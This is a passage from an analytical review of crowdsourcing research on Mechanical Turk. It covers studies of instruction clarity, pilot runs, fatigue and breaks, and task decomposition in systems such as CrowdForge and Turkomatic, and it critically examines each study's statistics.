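Gadiraju and colleagues also tried to measure how clear tasks on Mechanical Turk were. They separated goal clarity (whether the worker can tell what result the requester wants) from role clarity (whether the worker can tell what steps to take). They sampled 7,100 tasks posted between October 2013 and September 2014 and had five workers rate each one from 1 to 5.

The average rating was 3.77 for overall clarity and 3.76 for both goal clarity and role clarity. Goal and role clarity correlated about equally with the overall rating (0.85 and 0.86), so a requester has to explain both the result and the method. Clarity did not correlate with task complexity, so a requester cannot rely on a task's simplicity to prevent misreading.

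The researchers also trained a program to predict a task's clarity from its wording, price and other features. They call its predictions accurate because these differed from the workers' ratings by only 0.40 points on average. But the ratings varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If they roughly follow a bell curve, guessing the mean of 3.77 for every task would miss by about 0.42, so the program had learned very little. The result offers little support for using software to find flaws in a task description before the requester posts it, an idea that Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues later took up.

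Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, expected to document bad instructions but found mostly good ones. They took one task from each of 135 requesters, which avoided the skew in the other sample, where three requesters had posted about 2,800 of the 7,100 tasks. Three workers looked at a screenshot of each task and rated its vocabulary, the order of its instructions and how well it specified the data the requester wanted. The average rating was 4.10 out of 5, and 125 of the 135 tasks scored 3 or more.

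They suspect that requesters who wrote bad instructions got bad results and left, so a sample of current tasks comes mainly from requesters who wrote better ones. Of the 135 requesters, 128 had posted before. Raters who see only a screenshot may also miss problems that appear once work starts. The university request above, for example, seems clear until a worker finds two prices. Both studies therefore probably make instructions look clearer than they are in use.

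Neither set of ratings shows that clear instructions make answers more accurate, because nobody did the rated tasks. Gadiraju and colleagues report only that most workers believe clarity affects their performance. In Wu and Quinn's ratings, how well a task specified the data explained about half the variation in raters' confidence that they could answer correctly. That is suggestive, but the same people gave both ratings, and someone who liked a task might rate it higher on everything.

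### Worked examples

Wu and Quinn tested the effect on accuracy in a second study. They wrote eight versions of a task that asked workers to extract information from a picture and supply a shortened web address. One version broke all seven rules that guides for requesters commonly recommend. Each of the others followed just one rule, such as giving an example, naming the tools to use or explaining what would get an answer rejected. Fifteen workers did each version.

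Accuracy was 20 percentage points higher than in the rule-breaking version when the instructions gave an example, and 30 points higher when they named the tools. With so few workers, a difference had to reach 32 points to be statistically significant, so neither gain was. Both versions did significantly better than the one whose only improvement was that workers could answer each question without the others. Many workers had failed to shorten the address, and these were the two rules about how to do it. Wu and Quinn conclude that requesters should name the tools and give examples. The advice is sensible, but their evidence is one small experiment on one task.

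Other evidence on examples is less encouraging. Manam and Quinn describe Fantasktic, a 2012 system by Gutheim and Hartmann that helped novices write tasks. It guided requesters through a form, previewed the task as workers would see it, and turned the requesters' sample answers into a short tutorial for workers. The form improved workers' answers significantly, but the preview and tutorial made no difference. The Human Macro's form also had a preview and encouraged writers to include an example, and its workers still missed the licence.

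Adding explanation can also deter workers. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, the version that explained the grounds for rejection had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. The share of workers who accepted the task after looking at it was 45 percentage points lower for this version than for the rule-breaking one. Wu and Quinn blame the length, although a list of reasons for refusing payment might also put people off. This may be why 77% of the requesters in their first study did not explain when they would reject work.

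### Trial runs and feedback before launch

Requesters can also test their instructions on a small scale. The Human Macro lets a writer try a request on one sentence or paragraph before paying for the whole document, but Bernstein and colleagues did not measure whether this helped. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a toolkit for collecting conversations from crowd workers, advises requesters to post a small part of the job first, because rerunning a badly designed job is expensive. Researchers seldom report doing this. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) found that 14 of the papers it reviewed (8.2%) described a pilot run to improve the instructions. Many others mentioned repeated rounds of testing without giving details.

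A trial with more workers is more likely to reveal that a request can be misread. If 30% of workers would misread a request, a trial with one worker has a 30% chance of exposing the problem. The chance is 66% with three workers and 92% with seven.

*Prototype Tasks* describes a strategy that the researchers built into Daemo, their own crowdsourcing market. Every new task had to go to between three and seven workers before launch. These workers did a few sample items and filled in a feedback form at the bottom of the page, and the requester then revised the design. According to Manam and Quinn, the revised tasks got better results than the originals. Workers seem willing to comment without extra pay, as they did in a 2017 study cited in *DialCrowd 2.0*.

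Requesters need to check the answers as well as the comments. Workers will say when they are confused, but they won't report a misreading they haven't noticed. For example, the workers who looked for pictures in the Human Macro study probably thought they had finished the task.

Manam and Quinn point out that trials on a few items also miss problems that appear only in others. Suppose a request asks for the name of the head of each university department, and one department in 20 has two heads. A trial on five departments has only about a 23% chance of including one with two heads.

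### Revising instructions during the job

Manam and Quinn's system, WingIt, deals with ambiguous instructions as workers find them. A worker either asks a question and proposes an answer or edits the instructions directly, and earns a bonus of 10 cents for a correct guess or 5 cents for a wrong one. In one mode, the worker waits up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct the guess. In the other, the worker continues as if the guess were right, and later workers see it too unless the requester overrules it.

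One study gave 304 workers 34 web-search tasks containing 65 deliberate ambiguities. Without any way to ask, workers got 39% of the answers right. When they could guess but got no immediate reply, they did little better, at 40% or 41%. When the requester replied, they got 63% or 64% right. It made almost no difference whether workers asked questions or edited the text.

The workers' guesses alone had no overall benefit. Correct guesses helped later workers and wrong ones misled them, and Manam and Quinn think the two effects cancelled out. Little found the same problem with blurred text, where everybody else accepted an early misreading.

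This is the best evidence that resolving ambiguity improves accuracy, but it probably overstates the gain for ordinary tasks, because each task in the study contained two deliberate ambiguities. The researchers also played the requester, so the answers were always prompt and well informed. Real requesters may be unavailable or may not have decided what they want.

Even with the requester's help, more than a third of the answers were wrong. Manam and Quinn expect accuracy to reach 100% once workers have found every ambiguity, but at best workers guessed only 25 of the 65 correctly. Some did not notice that there was anything to ask. When asked for the American release date of a *Power Rangers* film, several entered 22 March 2017, the Indonesian date. Manam and Quinn suspect they copied it from a panel above the search results, which at the time did not name the country.

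## Fatigue, boredom and interruption

A worker who understands the instructions and intends to follow them may still do worse work after four hours than after ten minutes. Requesters tend to call this fatigue, but the word covers at least four different problems, and fixing one can make another worse. Splitting a job into small tasks affects all four because it determines how often a worker repeats an action, stops, or starts something new.

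### Four problems called fatigue

A worker who spends her afternoons tagging photographs may become less attentive as each session goes on. If so, her speed and accuracy would fall towards the end of each sitting and recover after a rest, and a graph of her accuracy over several days would have a sawtooth pattern.

A worker may be bored rather than tired, meaning she could still do the task well but no longer wants to. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, give the example of a bored worker who copies and pastes sets of tags. A bored worker would therefore give faster and increasingly similar answers, and eventually quit. Speed alone doesn't prove boredom, because practice also makes people faster, but practice shouldn't make their answers worse.

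If the requester mixes in another kind of task, such as rating search results, the worker has to recall a different set of rules at each switch. Her first few answers after a switch would be slow or wrong and the next ones normal, no matter how long she had been working.

Finally, a worker's phone may ring while she is halfway through a photograph. She then loses time finding her place again, and she is less accurate if she has forgotten something she was keeping in her head. A call between two photographs would do much less harm.

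A short break may help a tired worker, but it also interrupts her. Changing tasks relieves boredom but requires her to adjust to different work. Averages over a whole job can also hide these effects, because practice may speed a worker up about as much as tiredness slows her down.

### Breaks in the middle of the work

Rzeszotarski and colleagues tested whether short breaks would keep Mechanical Turk workers going. They gave 270 workers one of three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge entries in a knowledge base, or making quick yes-or-no judgements about images. Each queue held at least an hour of work. Some workers got a comic to read from time to time. Others got a game in which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds, so on average they gained nothing. The rest had no breaks. Each combination of task and break condition had 30 workers.

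The researchers measured how much work people did before leaving. The table converts their regression estimates into average tasks per worker, assuming they used the standard form of the model.

| Task | No breaks | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Merging entries | 13 | 17 | 36 |
| Judging images | 48 | 22 | 71 |

The comic clearly kept people working longer on the Wikipedia and merging tasks, and the game did so on the Wikipedia task. On the image task, the game seems to have made workers quit sooner. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that it distracted them from nearly effortless judgements. The image task result is much weaker than the others (*p* = 0.042). With six comparisons, the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck is more than one in five.

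Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment showed that breaks can keep people at a task, but not that the workers had been tired, since some may have stayed to see the next comic. If tiredness had been making the answers less accurate, breaks should have improved them, although 30 workers per group is too few to detect a modest improvement.

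The same four researchers extended the idea in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015). According to one reader's notes on it, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, the diversions were a dice game played with the worker's earnings and a story told in instalments. A diversion came up about every ten minutes, and workers could skip it. Both kinds raised retention by 20% among people rating Wikipedia articles. Among people merging entries, the story raised retention about as much, but the game did not raise it. Among people labelling images, diversions lowered retention at first and raised it later, perhaps because a quick, easy task takes a while to become tedious. Accuracy did not change.

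The notes give no sample sizes, so it is hard to know how reliable the 20% figure is. The agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation either, because the team and the types of task were the same as in 2013. Still, keeping workers is useful to a requester, because a replacement has to learn the task, and the job stops if nobody replaces a worker who leaves.

### Switching, order and delay

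A program that splits up a job can hand out the pieces in any order and with any gap between them, so a worker might transcribe a line from one letter, wait, and then get a line from another. *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) studied how order and delay affect workers. A 2014 report by the same four people found that work took far longer with breaks between small tasks than in a continuous run, according to *Break It Down*, by Cheng, Teevan and colleagues.

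The order of tasks also seems to affect speed more than quality. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people did simple writing tasks faster after another task of the same type. In *Making the Switch*, 717 workers switched between input methods, including hand gestures. The order of the methods affected how long the tasks took but not how accurate the answers were. In *Task Sequence Design*, Yin, Chen and Sun had workers do three tasks in a row. The quality of a task was about the same whether an easier or a harder one came before it, which contradicts the prediction that switching hurts quality.

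Workers also switch tasks when nobody asks them to. *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing* reports that they did so every five minutes on average, and that those who switched more often seemed to do worse. Whenever the researchers detected multitasking, they encouraged workers to stay on the task, and this reduced switching. The link between switching and performance is suggestive at best, since someone bored by a task may both switch away from it and do it badly.

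If interruptions mostly slow workers down, they reduce the hourly earnings of workers on piece rates. In *The Gender Wage Gap on an Online Labour Market*, Adams analysed two million tasks on Mechanical Turk. Women earned 20% less per hour than men, although they chose similar tasks and had as much experience. Differences in when people worked explained half of the gap, because women's working time was more broken up, which affected how fast they finished tasks. A requester who paid by the task and looked only at the answers would not have noticed the slowdown.

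### Nine months of the same task

The short experiments don't show what happens to people who do one task for weeks. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers who labelled images to train machine learning systems. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of an image, others wrote questions and answers about an image, and others checked the questions and answers. The description work lasted nine months, and the other two jobs lasted three months each. The busiest 1% of description writers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

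Hata and colleagues expected quality to fall, but it hardly did. They compared the start and end of each worker's time on the job, for workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. They measured accuracy on the two writing tasks as the share of a worker's answers that a majority of other workers judged correct, and on checking as how often the worker agreed with the majority.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
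|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Checkers also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, while their accuracy stayed the same, as expected from practice.

The researchers call the fall in accuracy insignificant, and it probably is for a large set of image labels. It would matter more in a job where every step has to be right. The error rate in the description task rose from 2.1% to 3.4%, which would cut the chance of completing 36 independent steps without an error from 47% to 29%.

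Boredom can also affect work in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. A description can be true but so general that it would fit almost any picture. To look for this, Hata and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in a worker's writing that were unique. It fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions, so most people became only slightly more repetitive. But about 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers began to rely on stock sentences. These sentences were correct and would have passed an accuracy check, but they would have been of little use to a requester who wanted varied training data.

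Perhaps quality stayed level because workers had learned how good they needed to be. To test this, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 people to different acceptance rules on a new checking task. Each batch of 58 items included three attention checks, and a worker's rating was the share of their last 30 attention checks they had got right. Some workers needed a rating of 96% to be sure of acceptance, and others needed 70%. Only half of each group could see their rating.

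Workers in all four groups averaged between 93% and 95% on the attention checks, and the differences could be chance. People who knew that 70% was enough still scored about 94%. This is some evidence against the idea that workers do as little as they can get away with, although the checks were deliberately obvious. One paired "a very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress, so a worker could be fairly careless about the real items and still get it right.

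Workers differed from each other more than they changed over time, so their early work predicted their later work. A worker's average on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of the job with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for guessing that everyone would do as well as the average worker. For a requester worried about quality over a long job, choosing the right workers at the start probably matters more than scheduling breaks.

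### How leaving can hide fatigue

Mechanical Turk workers could stop whenever they liked, and those who stopped at the first sign of tiredness did not produce the bad work that would have shown it. Steady quality in these data therefore does not prove that people can label pictures indefinitely without tiring.

Fatigue can be hidden when tired workers quit. Suppose all workers are correct 90% of the time in their first hour, and half of them would fall to 80% in the second. If everyone stays, average accuracy in the second hour is 85%. If the tired half leave, it is still 90%. Comparing each worker's early and late accuracy, as Hata and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because the workers who left have no second hour to compare.

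In Hata and colleagues' acceptance experiment, 200 of the 267 workers who needed a rating of 96% and could see their score stopped once they dropped below it. Almost everyone in the equivalent 70% group carried on after falling below their threshold, and many climbed back above 96%. Workers facing the stricter rule mostly left instead of improving, so the requester saw steady quality from a shrinking group. Hata and colleagues think that tired workers may similarly have stopped or taken breaks.

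Including only workers who completed 100 tasks narrows the sample further, to about a quarter of the people who described images and about 5% of those who checked answers. These workers did most of the work, from 66% of the checking to 94.5% of the describing, so a requester would care mainly about their steadiness. But they chose to keep going, and they may tolerate repetition unusually well.

The researchers' measure of time could also hide fatigue within a day. They placed each task by how far through their total tasks the worker was. The halfway point might be one person's first task of the morning and another's last task of the evening, which would smooth out any daily rise and fall in fatigue. Sorting the tasks by how long the worker had been going since their last long pause would better test for this fatigue.

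A conclusive test would randomly assign people to longer or shorter sessions and pay them enough to stay. The closest example that Hata and colleagues cite is a study of United States Air Force personnel, whose thinking and physical condition got worse during long compulsory shifts. People who label data as employees, with hours to fill, may be more like the Air Force personnel than like Mechanical Turk workers, so the nine months of steady quality is weak evidence that their work would hold up.

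### Whether smaller tasks help

Cheng and colleagues tested what smaller tasks do for a single person. They recruited 110 people through a crowdsourcing company and gave each of them one kind of work, in a whole version and a split version:

- Arithmetic: adding up the ten prices on a receipt, or adding one price at a time to a running total.
- Sorting: putting seven lines of numbers in order by how many odd numbers each contained, or repeatedly choosing which of two lines had more.
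- Transcription: typing out about 30 seconds of an audiobook, or typing it in five parts divided at natural pauses.

Every participant did both versions with and without interruptions, in random order. Each interruption was a small sum that covered the screen until the participant solved it, and eight appeared about ten seconds apart. Cheng and colleagues excluded the time spent on interruptions from their measurements.

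Splitting the work made people slower on receipts and sorting, but not on transcription. Without interruptions, a receipt took 55 seconds in the whole version. The researchers reported that splitting it added about 42 seconds, although their statistical model implies about 19. People transcribing the whole clip already paused the audio as they went, so the split version was probably close to what they would have done anyway.

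People also made fewer mistakes with the split versions. The model's estimated error rate for receipt totals is about 10% for the whole task and 5% for the split one. The estimate for receipts alone is rough, but the improvement across all three kinds of work is very unlikely to be due to chance. On average, 77% of participants found the split version easier, and their ratings of mental workload were 6% to 9% lower.

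Someone adding up a receipt in their head has to remember the running total while finding the next price. In the split version, the total is written down. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why people made fewer errors. If so, part of the benefit comes from recording intermediate results, and people working on the whole receipt might get the same benefit by writing down the running total.

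The evidence on interruptions is weaker. Interruptions slowed people who were adding up whole receipts, but Cheng and colleagues say that the split versions took about the same time with or without interruptions. This may be because people doing short pieces are more often between pieces when something interrupts them. But a direct test of whether splitting reduced the delay gave a *p*-value of about 0.10. For receipts, the estimated saving was 3 seconds, with a standard error of 13. Interruptions did not affect the number of mistakes in either version.

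So splitting helped with these tasks because people had less to hold in mind at once. The experiment took under half an hour, so it cannot show whether smaller tasks also help people who have been working all day. It also differs from crowdsourced decomposition because one person did all the pieces in a row. If ten workers each add one price to a running total, nobody has to remember the total, but each has to wait for the previous worker, and a mistake by the third carries into every later total.

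Cheng and colleagues doubt that splitting would help with very small tasks, such as sorting three lines that a person can easily remember. They also point out that many complex tasks have no obvious places to divide them. Receipts have lines and speech has pauses, but someone has to decide where to divide an essay.

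## Workers who split the task themselves: CrowdForge and Turkomatic

Workers in Little's medical-forms system drew the rectangles that divided up each page, but Little had already decided to cut the forms into fields. An essay has no fields, and the requester may not know the subject well enough to plan it. CrowdForge and Turkomatic, two systems from the early 2010s, let requesters leave some or all of the planning to workers. In CrowdForge, the requester sets the stages and workers choose the parts of an article. In Turkomatic, workers also decide what the stages are and when a piece is small enough to do. Workers can therefore get the split wrong, and a mistake in it affects everyone who works on the job afterwards.

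### Partition, map and reduce

Boris Smus built CrowdForge with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, including Aniket Kittur, who had run the Wikipedia rating experiments. They borrowed the design from MapReduce, a method for processing large amounts of data on many computers at once. A CrowdForge job has three kinds of task:

- Partition: a worker splits the job into parts, for example by writing the headings of an article.
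- Map: a worker does one small piece of work on one part, such as finding a fact to go under a heading.
- Reduce: a worker combines several results into one, such as a handful of facts into a paragraph.

In *CrowdForge*, Smus compares this with CastingWords, a company that transcribed long recordings by sending overlapping segments to Mechanical Turk workers. CastingWords needed people only for the map step, because software can cut the audio at pauses and join the finished pieces of text. Smus argues that software may not be able to do the cutting and joining in more complex jobs, so people have to do those steps too.

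The requester writes a template for each kind of task and specifies the order. CrowdForge's program then posts the tasks, checks every few minutes for results, and uses each result to create the next tasks. If a worker writes an outline with seven headings, the program posts fact-finding tasks for all seven, so the requester doesn't have to know the number of parts in advance.

### The New York City articles

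CrowdForge's designers first used it to write short encyclopedia articles about New York City. One worker wrote an outline. For each heading, several workers each submitted one fact and a link to a web page that supported it. Another worker turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the program arranged the paragraphs into an article.

CrowdForge split research from writing because its designers doubted that anyone on Mechanical Turk would research and write a whole paragraph for the usual pay. One of the articles had seven sections and took 36 tasks. If the outline took one task and each section's paragraph took one, the other 28 were fact-finding tasks, or four per section.

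The five articles took an average of 36 HITs and cost an average of $3.26 each, or about 9 cents a HIT. For comparison, the designers paid eight workers $3.05 each to write an article alone. Fifteen new workers then rated each article from 1 to 5 on use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and how much they liked it.

| Articles about New York City | Number | Average length | Average rating |
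|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a group through CrowdForge | 5 | 658 words | 4.01 |
| Written by one worker | 8 | 393 words | 3.75 |
| Simple English Wikipedia entry | 1 | not given | 3.95 |

The group articles also varied less in quality, with fewer poor ones. This is a good result for people who never spoke to each other, but the 0.26-point gap comes from only 13 articles and is on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). The group articles were also two-thirds longer, and raters may have given credit for length. Nobody reported checking the articles for accuracy.

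The single writers also got $3.05 however short their articles were, so they had the usual piece-rate reason to hurry. The experiment therefore shows that, for about three dollars, a few dozen workers doing small tasks produced better articles than one worker writing alone. A writer with a reason to care about the article might have done better than either.

Splitting helped most where nobody would do the whole job. In another test, the designers wanted a chart comparing cars for a suburban family with two children. One worker listed what the family should look for, such as safety, and another listed suitable cars. The two lists became the rows and columns of an empty table. Other workers found facts for each cell, and a third group condensed those facts into a sentence. The chart took 54 HITs and cost $3.70. When the designers offered workers more than $3.70 to make such a chart alone, nobody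 did.

### One bad outline

A poor outline does much more damage than a poor fact, which spoils at most a sentence or so and which the paragraph writer may leave out. One of the five New York articles had a poor outline. Fact-finders looked for facts under its headings, writers turned those facts into paragraphs, and the article came out badly, although the later workers may all have done what the requester asked. Extra votes on the facts or paragraphs would not have repaired the article. The group's average of 4.01 includes it.

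Only one worker wrote each outline, so the designers tested a way to add redundancy at that step. They asked 20 workers to outline an article about the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. They then formed 20 random sets of three outlines and gave each set to a new worker, who had to merge the three without adding anything new. They paired every original outline with every merged one and asked workers which would lead to a better article. Each rater also had to identify matching elements in the two outlines, to make sure they read both.

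Raters preferred the merged outline to the original 61% of the time. Seven of the 20 originals won 35% or less of their comparisons, and no merged outline did that badly. The most popular original won 74% of its comparisons. Three merged outlines did better, and the best won 90%.

The designers took this as a sign that combining several workers' outputs can work better than voting on them. But they compared merged outlines with single outlines that nobody had voted on, and voting would also have improved on those. If voters could always pick the best of three outlines, their choice would be better than a fourth outline 75% of the time, because each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Real voters are less reliable, so the true figure would be lower, but it could easily match 61%. The experiment shows that a second look at the outline helps, but not whether merging or voting is better.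 Raters also judged only what they expected of each outline, since nobody wrote the articles.

Either way, the precaution is cheap, because two more outlines and a merging task would add three tasks to a job of 36. If one outline in five is bad, as in the New York articles, the chance that three independent ones are all bad is under 1%. Five articles are too few to estimate the true rate, but extra money is clearly better spent on the outline than on a random fact. Little recommended this kind of selective redundancy.

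### A news story from a research paper

CrowdForge then tested a job chosen because it might fail. The crowd was asked to turn a *Science* paper into a newspaper story. The paper used an artificial music market to study how social influence makes some songs popular. Reading the whole paper was too much for a Mechanical Turk task, and a worker who read only part of it might miss the point.

Two professional journalists helped break such a story into its usual parts, including an opening (the "lead"), an account of what the scientists did and found, and quotations from experts. The full plan had 31 subtasks and yielded 262 pieces of work for about $100. That cost excludes the time the researchers and journalists spent on the plan, parts of which they had to redo several times.

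At first, for instance, the designers gave workers the paper and asked for the one thing a general reader should know about it, but workers could not do this. The task worked better when workers read only the abstract, in which the scientists had already summarised the paper, and saw an example that paired another paper's abstract with its news lead. The designers found that such an example showed what they wanted more clearly than instructions did.

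Four judges (a journalist, the first author of the *Science* paper, a graduate student and one of CrowdForge's designers) rated 16 leads and eight descriptions of the research on a seven-point scale. The leads' average ratings ranged from 1.25 to 6.25. The descriptions did worse, from 1.8 to 4.4, perhaps because their writers still had to read a whole experiment. The journalist was impressed that seven of the first ten leads mentioned the main news, that social influence helps determine what succeeds.

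None of the leads or descriptions mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The workers who wrote them may have seen too little of the paper, but that can't be the whole explanation, because "unpredictability" is in the paper's title. The scientist said that many professional reporters had missed the point too, and the journalist thought that general readers and academics care about different things. So the crowd may have made the same choice that a newspaper would have.

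The omission still shows a weakness in how the job was split. Each worker handled a lead or a description, and no one was assigned to compare the finished parts with the paper to see what was missing. Voting for the best of the 16 leads could not have fixed this, because none of them contained the finding. The designers suggested that professional editors could polish the crowd's work, but the journalist said that editors expect a draft to contain the main points already because they don't plan to do more reporting. An editor would therefore probably fix clumsy sentences without learning about the missing result.

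### When small pieces stop working

CrowdForge describes three conditions under which its approach breaks down. One is that some jobs don't divide into pieces small enough for one worker. The science story came close to this limit, since someone had to read and summarise each experiment in full. According to the paper, this step would probably have gone worse if the experiments had been longer or harder.

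Parts of a job may also depend on each other. When four people each look for a fact about the same heading, nothing prevents them from finding the same one. If there are ten obvious facts about New York's history and each worker picks one at random, at least two of the four will pick the same fact about half the time. Showing workers what others have found would prevent this, but it gives them more to read, and they may follow the first person's idea, as Little's blurred-text readers did.

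Finally, splitting a job, checking the pieces and recombining them can take more work than splitting saves. The designers give the example of an article cut into separate sentences, which workers would then have to join into paragraphs. Joining them would probably take longer than writing the paragraphs. For jobs that can't be divided, they recommend hiring a skilled person on a different market.

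CrowdForge let workers decide what the parts were, but the requester still had to specify every stage in advance, and the system did not allow repeated splitting. A worker assigned to "History" who thought it needed three subsections could not create them unless the requester had planned for it.

### How Turkomatic splits a job

Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann removed that limit in Turkomatic, which they published in 2012. The requester only describes the job in ordinary English. As Chilton, Little and colleagues, in *Cascade*, summarise it, Turkomatic asks workers to break down the task and then creates subtasks for more workers. A subtask can go through the same process, so the tree can grow to any depth. Its designers call the method price-divide-solve, and in outline it works like this:

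```
do(task):
    ask a worker: is this task small enough for the price offered?

    if yes:
        collect several answers from workers
        let other workers vote for the best answer
        return the winning answer

    if no:
        collect several plans that split the task into subtasks
        let other workers vote for the best plan
        for each subtask in the winning plan:
            do(subtask)
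        ask a worker to combine the results
        return the combined result
```

Suppose a requester asks for an essay on the history of tea and offers 20 cents a task.

1. Price. A worker says that an essay is too much work for 20 cents.
2. Divide. Three workers propose plans. Voters choose the plan with two steps: "List the main events in the history of tea" and "Write the essay from the list."
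3. The program starts again with the first subtask. A worker says that the list is worth 20 cents, several people write one, and voters pick the best.
4. The program moves to the second subtask. A worker says it is still too big, and voters choose a plan that splits it into an introduction, a middle and a conclusion.
5. Workers accept each of these as small enough and write them.
6. A worker joins the three passages into an essay, which completes the second subtask. Another worker combines the list and the essay, mostly by throwing away the list.

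The requester writes only the original sentence, and strangers make every decision after that. A worker who thinks the list is too big a job will split it further, and a worker who accepts the whole essay for 20 cents will probably write it badly. The worker who writes the conclusion relies heavily on the planner's instructions. If the planner wrote only "Write the conclusion", that worker may not know what the introduction said the essay would cover. The splitting stops only when workers judge that a task is small enough.

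### Essays, a road trip and IKEA chairs

The designers first tested Turkomatic without any help from the requester. Workers successfully finished one essay in seven subtasks. Another essay starved, meaning it stopped because no worker would accept the remaining tasks. Workers planning a road trip produced 55 subtasks, and their lists repeated each other. When asked for the chairs of university departments, workers submitted chairs from IKEA.

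A workflow starves when it has work left and nobody to do it. It derails when workers do plenty of work but keep creating subtasks without finishing, or drift from the goal, as in the road trip and department chairs examples. A requester can see starvation because nothing happens, but derailment is harder to notice because workers are busy and being paid.

Four causes explain these outcomes, and more than one could affect the same job.

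Workers were confused about how small to make subtasks, and planners had no clear sense of how much the next worker would do for the price. A job stalls if the pieces are too large for anyone to want, and it never ends if planners keep splitting small ones. Workers paid a fixed price also have a reason to call a task too big, because splitting it may be quicker than doing it.

They also separated steps that one person had to do in sequence. If one worker is told to "decide what you want to argue" and another to "write your argument", the second can't use any thoughts the first didn't write down. Planning a drive has the same problem, because the second day's route starts where the first day's ended. A worker given only the second day has to guess, wait or plan the whole trip again. Workers have good reason to skip a step they can't do as written, so this mistake can also leave a job without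 workers.

Context was lost as the tree grew, because some of the original request could drop out each time a worker rewrote part of a job as a subtask. A person who reads "find the chairs of computer science departments" knows that the requester wants people. If a planner shortens this to "make a list of chairs", a worker could reasonably list furniture. Missing context can also lead to repeated lists, because workers can't see what others have already listed on different branches.

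Finally, some workers wrote poor instructions for others. In the earlier studies of misread instructions, the instructions came from requesters, who knew what they wanted. In Turkomatic, most came from workers who had first seen the job a few minutes earlier and who earned the same whether or not the next worker understood them. These workers usually never saw the resulting answer, so they couldn't learn from a wrong one as a requester might.

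Lost context and poor instructions are hard for an observer to tell apart, but they need different remedies. Showing every worker the original request would probably have prevented the IKEA answer, even with a badly worded subtask. It would have done little for the essay steps that need to be done by the same person, since a worker can see the whole request and still not know what another person was thinking.

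Two essays had opposite outcomes, so one run of a job is weak evidence of whether workers can plan that kind of job. A single worker's plan or refusal early in the process can decide how the job ends.

### Why the tree keeps growing

Some arithmetic shows how easily a job reaches 55 subtasks. Suppose that workers split any given subtask with probability *q*, and that each split makes *m* new subtasks on average. One subtask then leads to *qm* new ones at the next level, (*qm*)² at the level below that, and so on. If *qm* is less than 1, the average total, including the subtask at the start, is

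1 + *qm* + (*qm*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *qm*)

If workers have a 25% chance of splitting each subtask into three parts, each subtask grows into four on average. At 32%, it grows into 25. Above one in three, the average has no limit, and some jobs never finish. A small increase in how often workers split can therefore make a manageable job unmanageable.

This simple model is too pessimistic if planning works as it should, because the pieces get easier further down the tree and *q* falls. But *q* falls only if workers recognise that a piece is now easy, and they can't do that when they are confused about how small a subtask should be. "Pack for the trip" is a small task, but someone asked whether to split it can always find parts, such as clothes, food, documents and a spare tyre.

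### Why votes did not fix the plans

Turkomatic had other workers vote on plans to catch bad ones, but collecting more votes did not help because voters preferred more detailed plans. A plan with ten steps probably looks more careful than one with three, and voters neither carry out the plan nor pay for it. A plan's length was much easier to judge than whether strangers could do the steps separately and whether the results would fit together.

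Adding voters makes a bad choice more likely when most voters prefer the wrong option. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of picking the more detailed of two plans, even when it is worse. A panel of five will pick it 84% of the time, and a panel of fifteen 95% of the time. That choice can create far more work. By the arithmetic above, if workers split a quarter of all subtasks, three-part plans produce an average of four tasks per subtask, while with four-part plans the average has no limit.

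The same preference might explain part of CrowdForge's result with merged outlines. A worker who combined three outlines could keep headings from all of them, so the merged outlines may have been longer, and raters may have liked them partly for that reason. A longer outline did limited harm in CrowdForge, because the requester had fixed the number of stages and each extra heading added only a few tasks. In Turkomatic, workers could split each extra step into subtasks and then split those again.

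A better vote would show voters one step at a time and ask whether they would do it for the price, knowing only what is written there. They could answer this from what they see, without having to choose the best plan. If most say no, the step is too large or too vague. Turkomatic's workers answered a similar question about price, but only after a plan was accepted. Asking it earlier would let the program reject the whole plan or split the step. The suggestion is untested, and it would still miss two steps that are clear individually but duplicate each other.

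### Expert workers and a supervising requester

A second test of Turkomatic changed who took part. Some runs used five expert workers, and in others a requester supervised the crowd. Turkomatic shows the requester the growing plan while people work on it, and the requester can rewrite subtasks, change answers or ask for new ones.

The designers concluded that a crowd planning without supervision succeeds only partly and that a requester's intervention improves quality substantially. This fits the causes of failure, since the requester knows what the job is for and is the only person who sees the whole tree. A requester who wanted the names of professors would notice that a subtask about "chairs" could mean furniture, and would fix it in a few seconds, before any worker had looked up furniture prices.

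Supervision works best near the top of the tree, where correcting a misleading step in the first plan improves every subtask below it. Correcting the same mistake after 55 subtasks means paying for most of the work again. But supervision takes time that the requester hoped to save, and it works only when the requester can recognise a bad plan. A requester who needs the crowd because they don't understand the subject may approve the detailed plan for the same reason that voters did.

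Expert workers are a different remedy, because they bring skill and experience but can't supply information the requester left out. They may have a better sense of how large a task should be, and five people who know the system may write clearer instructions for each other. The group was also much smaller than the usual crowd, so one person could probably see several parts of the same job, which might explain part of any improvement.

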